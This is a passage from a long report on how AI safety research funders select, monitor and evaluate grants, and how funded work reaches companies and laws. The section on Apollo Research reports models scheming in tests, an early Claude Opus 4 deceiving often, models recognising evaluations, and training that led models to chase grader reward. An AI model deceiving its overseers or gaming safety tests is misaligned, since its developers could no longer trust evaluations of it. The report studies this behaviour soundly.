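This separation is sensible, but it covers only one decision. AISI also planned for sponsors to review the first-stage applications, and it lets them hold progress meetings with the winners. The same person could therefore help shortlist, design and monitor a project. Sponsors who know a project that well will notice problems early, but they may find it hard to report that a plan they shaped was poor.

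Sponsors also make it harder for the panel to judge a team. A clear research plan may reflect the applicants' ability or their sponsor's. The difference matters mainly if the team then works without the sponsor's close involvement.

### Separate scores for each funder

Every funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria. AISI does not appear to have published those criteria or explained how the selection board combined the scores. The funders include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total. Anthropic and Amazon were members from the start, but OpenAI and Microsoft may have had no part in choosing the first 60 projects, because the government announced their support on the same day as the grants.

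AI companies can judge better than most academics whether their engineers could use a method. But they have a stake in which flaws researchers look for, the same kind of conflict of interest that the OpenAI Foundation faces. A company could influence the choice of projects without vetoing any of them. Suppose four funders contribute £5 million each. Three follow the panel's ranking, and the fourth, an AI company, pays only for research that would improve its own training methods. A proposal to look for flaws in the company's models can compete for only £15 million of the £20 million. Outsiders could look for such a pattern if AISI published how much each funder gave to each project.

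### Paying for milestones

Teams send AISI reports on milestones agreed in advance, and AISI pays them monthly in arrears. A team with £600,000 for six months might spend £100,000 in the first month, report what it has done and then be reimbursed. If the work does not appear, AISI can stop paying long before it has paid out the whole grant. The Long-Term Future Fund had no such protection when it gave $100,000 to a game developer whose game a critic could not find two years later.

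The disadvantage is that the team needs £100,000 before it receives anything. A university can usually cover this, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. AISI can pay in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

AISI recommended projects of four to six months and considered longer ones case by case. Milestones suit short projects, because a team can predict fairly well what it will be doing in month four, but they suit exploratory research less well, because an early result may make the rest of the plan pointless. The short timetable is also hard to reconcile with AISI's invitation to researchers who were only beginning to explore alignment. AISI would not pay for training, saying that teams should already have the skills they needed.

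At the end of the project, the team submits a report and AISI's staff check whether the team has met all the agreed outcomes. AISI accepts papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes as deliverables. Most of these are outputs, so a team can meet its agreed "outcomes" before anyone else has used its work. AISI may also require an impact assessment, but does not explain what this would involve.

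One of the 60 projects illustrates the difference between finishing and having an impact. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a standard training method will reach. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. They plan to test it at a meaningful scale and see whether it can steer training towards better-aligned models. The project could end in several ways:

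| What happens | Has the team finished? | Has the project had an impact? |
|---|---|---|
| The method works, but companies keep their present ones | Yes | Not yet |
| The method fails at scale, and the team explains why | Yes | Some, if other researchers then avoid a dead end |
| The team drops its last tests to pursue a better idea, which a company adopts | Not under the original plan | Possibly a large one |
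| The method works, and a company uses it to make its models safer | Yes | Possibly a large one, unless the company would have found it anyway |

Even if 57 of the 60 teams delivered everything they promised, that would show only that AISI had chosen reliable teams and monitored them well.

Teams also help set their own milestones, and a team that wants to be paid on time has a reason to choose easy ones, such as "submit two papers", that reveal little about the research. Sponsors can insist on milestones such as "test whether the method still works on a model ten times larger", which is just as easy to check and would change what people believe about the method. This may be the most useful thing sponsors do for later evaluation.

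### The missing second round and the departure to Resolution

In February 2026, AISI and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* both promised a second round that summer, but it did not open, and AISI gives no reason. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

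AISI does not appear to have published any final reports from the first round, or a plan for evaluating the programme as a whole. Some reports may already exist, since a six-month project that began in February would have ended in August. But many of the projects are probably longer, because the grants average about £450,000, which is a lot for six months of academic work. It is too early to treat the lack of publications as a sign of failure.

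A more immediate concern is who will read the reports. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team announced that they were founding Resolution. Resolution says this team ran the Alignment Project. Neither AISI nor Resolution appears to have said who now oversees the 60 grants.

Payments can continue after a sponsor leaves, because each funding agreement is between the funders and the grantee's institution. The main loss is the sponsor's knowledge of the project. When a team wants to change its plan, someone at AISI must decide whether the team has found a better question or is behind schedule. A sponsor who helped write the plan could tell fairly easily, but a replacement may have to rely on the list of deliverables. The final check would then depend even more on counting outputs.

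The people who left may still follow the projects closely. Resolution's listed interests include Scientist AI (an approach to building safe AI systems) and mechanism design (the economics of rules and incentives). The Alignment Project funded Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero to work on the first, and a team of economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to work on the second. If Resolution builds on these projects, grantees can cite that as real use of their research. But it would be weaker evidence than use by strangers, because some of the users would have run the programme. AISI could ask the people who left for written notes on each grant and have outside experts judge the results.

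### ARIA's programme directors

ARIA is a government agency for risky research, modelled on the US defence research agency DARPA. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies that the AI's actions are safe.

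ARIA (2024) sets out how a programme director selects projects. Applicants first send a concept paper of up to three pages, and ARIA encourages or discourages a full proposal. The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, then score each full proposal and meet to discuss it. None of the reviewers may have a conflict of interest, and a director with a conflict hands the proposal to another director. The scores are only advisory. The director proposes the set of projects that would best serve the programme as a whole, defends it at an internal meeting and must get the chief executive's approval.

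ARIA expects good proposals to "spike", or be very strong on some criteria and weak on others. An unconventional proposal that would probably fail AISI's feasibility test could therefore get ARIA funding if the programme director believed in it. The director's freedom to choose is valuable because expert reviewers often disagree even about good proposals, but it also means that a single mistaken assumption can affect every project in the programme.

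Safeguarded AI has already had this problem. David Dalrymple, its first director, designed it around a forecast of AI progress that proved too slow. ARIA made several changes as a result:

| When | What ARIA changed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning and moved the money to software tools | AI companies would soon develop many of the same abilities anyway |
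| Early 2026 | Dropped a second funding call for uses in physical systems, and moved the focus to cybersecurity | AI was advancing faster than expected, and cybersecurity was more urgent |
| Spring 2026 | Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser | Directors serve fixed terms, and Dalrymple chose to change roles |
| May 2026 | Published a new plan aimed at making society more resilient | International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely |

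The cancelled award would have gone to one nonprofit. ARIA had offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. ARIA (2025) set a proposal deadline of 1 October 2025 and planned for the winner to work from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Under ARIA's published rules, reviewers would have met the shortlisted teams to discuss their technology and how they would govern themselves.

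Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that, shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues he would more likely than not choose none of the teams. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluator METR matched his impression. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop, and the chief executive approved the idea on a call.

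This is a rare public example of a funder acting on a counterfactual judgement. Dalrymple argued that the research would add little because AI companies would reach the same results without ARIA's money. Later progress at least partly supports him. By June 2026, Resolution cited the settling of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures as a dramatic example of frontier models doing mathematical research.

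The speed of the decision also has a drawback. ARIA requires outside reviewers before it awards money, but Dalrymple mentions none in describing the decision to cancel. The teams that had prepared proposals lost much of the benefit of their work, and the best of them might have had ideas that AI companies were not pursuing. Nobody outside ARIA can check whether they did, because ARIA stopped the competition before choosing a winner.

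The second change was less drastic. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects on physical systems would run to their scheduled end, and a few teams that had made exceptional progress might receive extensions. One existing team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. Extending only the best projects makes good use of early results, but ARIA has not published how it measures exceptional progress.

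ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that fixed terms, typically three years, force directors to cut projects that are not working. Safeguarded AI offers little evidence of this so far. ARIA cancelled one competition and one planned call, but it does not appear to have ended any funded project early. Cancelling a competition or call is easier than ending a project, because it disappoints applicants but does not require the director to admit that a chosen project has failed.

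A new director might find that admission easier to make because they have less to defend. But this handover gives only limited independence, because Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began.

### What counts as success for Safeguarded AI

Ammann's new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, defines success narrowly as credible demonstrations before the programme ends and the tools that make them possible. Ammann expects most of the impact to come later, as other people build on the tools or change their minds about what mathematical proof can achieve. This theory of change is clear, and it implies that the most important effects will be hard to observe before 2028.

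The demonstrations should be unusually easy to check. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. One aims to protect code on millions of Android devices. According to the call for further proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team" will attack each system they build. A computer checks the proofs, and the red team looks for assumptions that the proofs left out.

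This is much better evidence than a grantee's own report, and ARIA can collect it every two months. But it mainly shows whether software is secure. Secure software may limit the damage a misaligned AI system could do, but it does not change the system's goals. The programme has become easier to evaluate partly because it has moved away from its original question.

According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, ARIA is due to tell applicants in its latest funding cycle the result by 30 November 2026, and it may choose to fund none of them.

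### The National Science Foundation's programme

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme began in 2023 as a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It planned to spend $20 million over two years on systems that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. If the $20 million includes this grant, NSF contributed the other $15 million, or three dollars for each of Open Philanthropy's. The grant attracted that $15 million to safety research only if NSF would otherwise have spent it on something else, which neither funder has shown.

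Usually three to ten outside experts review each proposal, and NSF staff make the decision. The reviewers consider the proposal's potential to advance knowledge and benefit society, and whether the plan includes a way to assess its own success. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) allowed Open Philanthropy to watch the process and read the reviews without the reviewers' names, but gave it no vote and barred its employees from taking part in any proposal. A private funder therefore has much less influence than the Alignment Project allows.

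NSF also tried to exclude research relabelled as safety work, a problem that had worried Open Philanthropy after the 2015 competition. It would not fund work that improved safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy. Applicants had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which their system would be safe, and explain how they would test this. The larger projects, worth $800,001 to $1.5 million, had to include experiments on a real system.

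The first 11 projects received $10.9 million. According to NSF, they include a monitor that can take over from a home robot, stress tests for self-driving cars and safer control of power systems. Only two, led by researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, are mainly about AI that generates text or other content. The programme therefore covers safety in a wider and more traditional sense than alignment research does.

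Grantees send NSF a report every year and a final report when the project ends. Within 120 days of finishing, they must also write a short account of the results for the general public, which NSF posts unedited. NSF delays further funding to grantees who miss a report. It shares the annual and final reports with Open Philanthropy, which therefore knows more about the projects than the public does. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an assessment of its $5 million grant.

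So far, most of what the public can read describes what projects intend to achieve. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025), a summary for a meeting of grantees, reports as the project's impact that the research "could effectively facilitate robust learning-enabled systems". The public abstract of *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* likewise states that the results "are expected to boost" trust. Such language is natural in the middle of a project, but readers can't use it to tell a promising project from a disappointing one.

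The final public reports may be more informative. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes two of the first awards, which went to teams with members at the University of Pennsylvania. A three-year project that began around late 2023 would end in late 2026, and its public report would be due by spring 2027. Four-year projects would report in 2028. But the researchers will be describing their own work, and NSF will not correct or grade the reports.

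NSF does not try to measure the impact of each grant. It argues that evaluating a small project in isolation is unlikely to be meaningful, and that funders should look for wider benefits across many projects. Individual researchers only have to show that they did what they promised. This is reasonable, because one team can rarely prove that its work made, for example, self-driving cars safer.

But the argument makes NSF responsible for evaluating the programme as a whole. NSF would call the programme a success if future developers can explain, with rigorous evidence, why their systems are safe in unpredictable conditions. It set no deadline or numerical target for this test, and developers might meet it because of research that NSF did not fund. A fairer test would be to ask developers in a few years which methods they rely on and trace how many came from the programme.

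### What an outsider can learn

The three programmes are open about different things:

| | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | A selection board, after a panel's review and any separate scores from funders | The programme director, with the chief executive's approval | NSF staff, advised by outside reviewers |
| What is public about the choice | Criteria, totals and a list of winners | The process, the programme's plan and a list of recipients | Criteria, award amounts and abstracts |
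| What grantees report | Milestones and a final report, to AISI | Progress, to a director who can redirect the work | Yearly and final reports to NSF, and a public summary |
| Best public evidence of results so far | Papers by individual teams | Reasons for each change of plan | Papers and statements of expected benefits |

Of the three funders, ARIA has explained its decisions most fully, including what it changed and why. NSF will eventually provide the fullest set of public project reports. For the Alignment Project, AISI has published how it intended to choose projects, but there is little public information about what happened afterwards.

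ARIA's openness is largely voluntary. Parliament excluded it from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents from most public bodies. mySociety's *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) points out that the act already protects some kinds of information, and that very few organisations have an exemption of their own. According to Westminster Brief's *ARIA*, a minister told the House of Lords in July 2025 that the agency publishes its grant recipients, operating costs and accounts. But Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* describes how ARIA resisted a request for details of its spending and lost under separate rules on environmental information.

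Outsiders can see from a list of recipients where the money went, but to judge a director's choices they would also need the reviewers' scores, the projects the director rejected and the progress reports. ARIA marks even the description of its selection process "Not for public distribution", though it has put the document on its website.

### Whether accountability favours safe projects

ARIA was created partly in response to a common criticism of public research funding, that it discourages officials from taking risks. An official who backs a failed project may have to explain it to auditors, journalists and politicians, but nobody asks about a breakthrough the official declined to fund. Applicants know this and propose work that will look successful in a report. This could be especially harmful in AI safety, because a team working on the problems of future systems has less to show after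 six months.

NSF's rules partly support the criticism. Every applicant had to plan tests using simulations, prototypes or real systems. MIRI would have struggled to meet this condition with its research on ideal reasoners, however good the research was. NSF did fund a theoretical project on generative AI at Harvard, so the rules left some room for theory. The Alignment Project looks less cautious, since it paid economists and physicists to bring untested ideas into the field.

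AISI accommodates risky research mostly by being flexible. It states no preference between quick and long-term results, or between theory and experiment. AISI may stop a grant or ask for part of the money back if a team cannot finish and has no valid reason. How well this rule protects risky research depends on which reasons AISI accepts, and it has published no examples.

The wording of a milestone can have a larger effect on whether a team meets it. Suppose a team thinks a new method has a 30% chance of working. If it promises to show that the method works, it has a 70% chance of missing its target, but if it promises to find out whether the method works, it can succeed either way. The second promise is also better for the funder, because the team has no reason to hide a negative result.

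ARIA answers that stopping work is part of being accountable. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), Matt Clifford, then its chair, calls the freedom to stop projects and redirect money "the essence of good stewardship". (Clifford resigned in September 2026 over a role at Anthropic, according to Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*.) The argument is strong when a funder explains what it stopped, as ARIA did with the £18 million award. It would be weaker if ARIA announced its changes of direction but did not disclose individual projects that had failed.

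The exemption from information requests is harder to defend on these grounds. Maurice Frankel of the Campaign for Freedom of Information noted that Americans make only 47 requests a year about DARPA, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*. DARPA is famous for risky research, so answering requests has evidently not stopped it from taking risks. openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) reports that the government had to release its internal reasons for the exemption, and that experts thought these reasons confirmed that its case was weak.

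In *Freedom of information rules are a poor tool for scrutinising research funding*, Womersley says he would not have exempted ARIA from them, because a blanket exemption "just looks bad", but he thinks many of the objections are knee-jerk reactions. He is probably right that information requests are a poor way to judge research, since a reader who obtained every milestone report from the Alignment Project would still not know whether the work mattered.

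Expert review some time after the grants end would be a better tool, and it need not make funders cautious if the reviewers judge the whole set of projects. Spending 1% of the Alignment Project's £27 million on review would provide £4,500 for each of the 60 grants. That would pay an expert to spend several days on each project, two years after it finished, reading the results and asking companies whether they had used them.

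## Tracing funded research into company practice and law

A company may tell an expert that it used a funded result, but this does not show that the grant made a difference. The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for such cases, where nobody can run an experiment. An evaluator writes down the grant's theory of change, looks for evidence of each step, and then tests rival explanations, such as another group's work or a plan the company already had. If the evidence supports each step and the rival explanations look weak, the evaluator can reasonably conclude that the grant contributed, but not how much.

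Evidence is most useful when it would be unlikely if a rival explanation were true. Suppose a company thanks a research group in its new safety policy. The group may have shaped the policy, or it may only have commented on a finished draft. A memo from the group that contains the policy's main ideas and predates the company's first draft would be much stronger evidence that the group shaped the policy.

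The evidence that a company or government has used a piece of research runs roughly from weak to strong:

| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in a paper | Another researcher knew of the work | Many cited papers never reach a company |
| Mention in a model's published safety report | The company thought the work worth reporting | It may have changed nothing |
| Method run on a model before release | The company gave the method time and access | The company may ignore the result |
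| Written commitment | The company has promised to act in a certain way | The company can rewrite the promise |
| Law | Companies face penalties for not complying | The law may demand little more than companies already do |

Credit is usually harder to assign further down the table. A paper cites its sources, but a law has many authors, any of whom could have got the idea from somewhere other than the funded research.

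### Apollo Research's tests for scheming

Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023 to Apollo Research, a new organisation that planned to study, among other things, how to detect deceptive models. The funder therefore identified this purpose when it made the grant, not with hindsight. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* records a second grant to the organisation, of $2,178,700, in May 2024.

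OpenAI was using Apollo Research's tests by August 2024. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists 16 releases up to July 2026 in which Apollo was involved: 12 by OpenAI, three by Anthropic and one by Meta. In December 2024 Apollo reported that OpenAI's o1 was capable of basic scheming and had used it as a strategy. OpenAI later worked with Apollo on a training method that significantly reduced scheming in tests but did not eliminate it.

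Apollo would probably have existed without Open Philanthropy. It launched with eight people in May 2023, according to Manifund, whose regrantors gave it $335,000 later that year. But the $3.7 million would have been hard to replace. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that the organization was still looking for long-term donors and that fundraising had taken meaningful time from technical work and management. Without the grants, the tests would probably have come later or covered less.

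The early money probably mattered most. By 2024 Apollo also had income from governments and frontier labs. It later received a grant from a fund whose backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. If the first donors had withdrawn then, the companies could have paid for much of the testing, but they would also have had more influence over an organisation that judges their models.

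The best-documented case is Claude Opus 4. Apollo tested an early version and found that it schemed so often in situations where deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic released a later version in May 2025. Taken alone, these facts suggest that an outside evaluator stopped a company from using a deceptive model.

But Anthropic says in its safety report on the model that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen. It attributed most of the problem to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it had not yet fixed. It also found that it had accidentally left out some relevant training data. So Anthropic would probably have fixed the problem without Apollo. A company has reason to claim it noticed a fault first, but the report describes Anthropic's own findings in detail. Apollo's main contributions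 were probably independent confirmation and a blunt public warning.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version, but it believed from its own similar tests that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* objects that auditors of ordinary computer systems check whether a fix has worked, and that an obvious fault can hide subtler ones. A commenter replied that this model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so attempting a fix and publishing the details was enough. This is a reasonable defence of the release, but Apollo's results are still not evidence about the model that customers received.

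### Why a passed test may not mean lower risk

A company can keep using a test after the test has stopped being informative. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the model was too aware of being tested for Apollo to produce meaningful results. Three months later, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had observed.

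Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being a schemer, and an honest model passes a test for scheming 95% of the time. If a schemer passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is a schemer to about 2%. If schemers learn to recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%. The company's safety report could look the same in both cases.

Apollo has itself published evidence of this problem. In one research note, it found that its tests for the precursors of scheming did little to predict results on its scheming tests. In July 2026 it noted that visible misbehaviour was becoming rarer in frontier models, but found that one common stage of training made models more inclined to do whatever they believed their grader would reward. Better behaviour in tests may therefore mean only that models have learned what graders reward.

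Better evidence of lower risk would be that a company delayed a release because of Apollo's findings, or that a model Apollo tested showed less deception in real use than a comparable model it had not tested. Apollo may be able to collect some evidence about deception in real use. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk* describes Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents at work and processes trillions of tokens (pieces of text) a month. But Apollo now sells Watcher, so someone outside the company should check any claim about how much harm it prevents.

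### Interpretability tools and a benchmark

In July 2023, two Manifund regrantors funded interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI model. They gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, and $2,500 to a project called Neuronpedia. Bloom used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people can try to interpret. Neuronpedia became a website where researchers can explore those parts.

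Bloom then worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that the company released in July 2024. According to Manifund, both DeepMind and Anthropic have used Neuronpedia. Use by companies is stronger evidence than citations, though this claim comes from a funder that was raising money. The evidence shows that the companies used the tools for research, but not that they used them to decide whether a model was safe to release.

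Bloom had already worked independently for six months, so he might have continued without the grant, but probably with less time for research. The $2,500 was Neuronpedia's first funding. Several other donors, including an OpenAI grant programme, later funded the project, and one of them might have done so sooner if Manifund's regrantors had declined. Neuronpedia began as a game and changed direction after the grant, so the regrantors deserve credit for choosing a capable developer but are unlikely to have foreseen the product that companies would use.

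Researchers have since become less confident in sparse autoencoders, the method behind these tools. Apollo wrote in its 2024 update that recent work had revealed practical and theoretical limits. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on a practical safety task and gave the method a lower priority. A funder who stopped tracking the tools in 2024 would have recorded only that they were adopted. The tools may still have been worth far more than $27,500, because they helped researchers discover the method's limits sooner.

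The WMDP benchmark is another project funded through Manifund that is clearly used but whose effect is uncertain. In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks directed $190,000 to the project, which paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Manifund calls it the standard test in research on unlearning, or removing such knowledge from a model. Without WMDP, researchers would probably have used several different tests, making their results harder to compare. But a model can do badly on the questions and still help an attacker in other ways, so a lower score is only indirect evidence of safety.

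### From METR's safety policies to state laws

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, to which Open Philanthropy gave $265,000 in general support in 2022. The team helped to develop the idea that a company should state in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, and which protections it must have in place before it trains or releases a model with them. The idea spread from one company to state law in just over two years:

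| Date | Step | What would probably have happened without METR |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first such policy and credits the METR team | Anthropic would have published some safety policy, perhaps with vaguer conditions for stopping |
| December 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their own versions | Both would have faced pressure to publish something, but the policies might have had less in common |
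| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks | Governments would still have sought promises, perhaps only on testing |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which makes large developers publish and follow a framework | California would probably have passed some transparency law, with different requirements |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | New York had its own bill, but its final version follows California's closely |

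The entries in the last column are judgements, and government pressure is the main rival explanation. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so most of them would have written something that autumn anyway. Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. He then commissioned an expert report that helped shape SB 53, which several advocacy groups sponsored.

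METR most plausibly contributed to the laws by supplying a model that companies had already accepted. Legislators could require what the largest developers were already doing, which made SB 53 harder to oppose. An evaluator could test this by asking the bill's drafters which documents they worked from.

The connection between Open Philanthropy's grant and the laws is weaker. The money was for general support, and other donors also paid for the team's work. Open Philanthropy may have contributed more through Karnofsky, who promoted the idea publicly in 2023 while on leave from the foundation. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so Anthropic's early adoption is weaker evidence of independent demand than later adoption by OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

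SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and sets no maximum level of risk, so its effect depends heavily on how good the frameworks are. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) cites ratings by SaferAI in which the highest-rated company, Anthropic, scores 35%. A company that combined the best practices in the industry would score only 59%. The law may still reduce risk by making it harder for a company to quietly abandon its promises, but it could also give legal force to frameworks that are too weak.

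### Coefficient Giving's published successes

Coefficient Giving's chief executive admitted in the March 2026 letter that for years he had struggled to describe the organisation's record crisply. The fullest public account of its record in AI safety is Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which it wrote to attract other donors. It gives nine kinds of example, with evidence of very different strength:

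| Grantee or work | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| Cybench and LAB-Bench, tests of cyberattack and biology skills | Used to test frontier models before release |
| Redwood Research | The UK's AI Security Institute now does similar research |
| Epoch AI | Praise from well-known people, and citations by newspapers and the UK government |
| MATS and BlueDot Impact | Numbers of alumni or students, and where some of them work |
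| Two think tanks, on the security of AI hardware and models | They explored the subject |

The account contains little about what would have happened without the grants. Epoch is a partial exception, because Coefficient Giving argues that companies often have little commercial reason to publish data like Epoch's. The chief executive is more careful about credit for a malaria vaccine, noting in the letter that a colleague who helped invent it as a student deserves much more credit than the foundation's later funding.

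Coefficient Giving admits one general mistake in AI safety, which is that it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that another fund had supported some of this work in the meantime. But neither the 2025 account nor Coefficient Giving's post of September 2026 names an AI safety grant that failed. The later post announces more than $70 million for Redwood and $68 million for Epoch. Like Open Philanthropy's later grants to the Future of Life Institute, these renewals show that the funder had confidence in the grantees, but they don't show what the earlier grants achieved.

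Readers can learn from a list of chosen successes that good grants are possible, which may be all a new donor needs to know, but not how often they happen, because readers do not know how many grants produced nothing. The list also roughly indicates the best results the funder can discuss publicly. None of the nine examples describes a company that changed a release decision, so there are probably few such cases among the unlisted grants, unless they are confidential.

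A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in 2026 that many of the most impressive successes were fairly sensitive, and advised people considering the job to ask grantmakers for examples. The claim is plausible, because a company may share its plans only in confidence and an official may not want to be seen taking advice from a donor's grantees. But outsiders cannot check claims about secret successes, and secrecy can also hide failures.

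Coefficient Giving could address this without revealing any details by letting an outside reviewer examine 30 AI safety grants, chosen at random from those at least three years old, and publish only the number with confirmed use. If the reviewer found six, the true rate would probably be between 8% and 39%. That range is wide, but donors would learn more about the typical grant from it than from another nine successes.

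### Policy research that nobody promotes

Some critics think funders pay for too many policy ideas and too few people to promote them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes this case, and its author, who runs a think tank that meets policymakers, acknowledges a stake in the argument. The post cites a 2025 estimate by Green-Lowe, of the Center for AI Policy in Washington, that about 203 full-time staff worked on US AI policy research and 56 on advocacy. The Center also had a stake, because it was an advocacy group that major safety funders had turned down.

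Green-Lowe listed 11 proposals that he thought nobody had developed far enough to adopt. In 2020, for example, the research group GovAI proposed that AI companies commit in advance to sharing extraordinary profits. He wrote that five years later, nobody had drafted a clause that a company could add to its charter. A funder who counted citations of GovAI's paper would have missed this.

One reply is that ideas should outnumber draft laws because many ideas turn out to be impractical or harmful. A reader who reviewed Green-Lowe's list thought only about a third of the proposals were clearly good. Another reply is that clumsy advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. The 2026 post answers that AI policy is already partisan, and that delay is more dangerous if the chance of catastrophe is high. People who think catastrophe is much less likely can reasonably prefer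 to wait for better ideas.

Funders also have practical reasons for caution. Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups benefit from donors who fit their politics, so one dominant funder cannot easily fill the gap. When it rejected the Center, it said that donations to lobbying groups are scarce because they get less favourable tax treatment. It also doubted the Center's political skills. These are fair reasons to reject one applicant, but they do not show that the overall balance between research and advocacy is right.

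The demand for traceable results may push funders towards research. A paper has an author, a date and citations, whereas a politician may change position after hearing the same argument from several groups over several years. The 2026 post argues that this repetition is what makes advocacy work, and that funders should stop treating it as waste. But repetition also makes each group's contribution harder to identify.

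Advocates have some measurable results. According to the post, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The obvious alternative explanation is that AI became more impressive. The author concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model and the White House meeting that followed may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than all the campaign groups combined.

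A funder could partly separate the effect of an advocacy group's visits from the effect of news about AI by asking the group to list 60 legislators it wants to meet and to choose at random which 30 to visit first. The news would reach both halves of the list, so if the first 30 were more likely than the other 30 to raise the subject six months later, the visits would probably be the reason.
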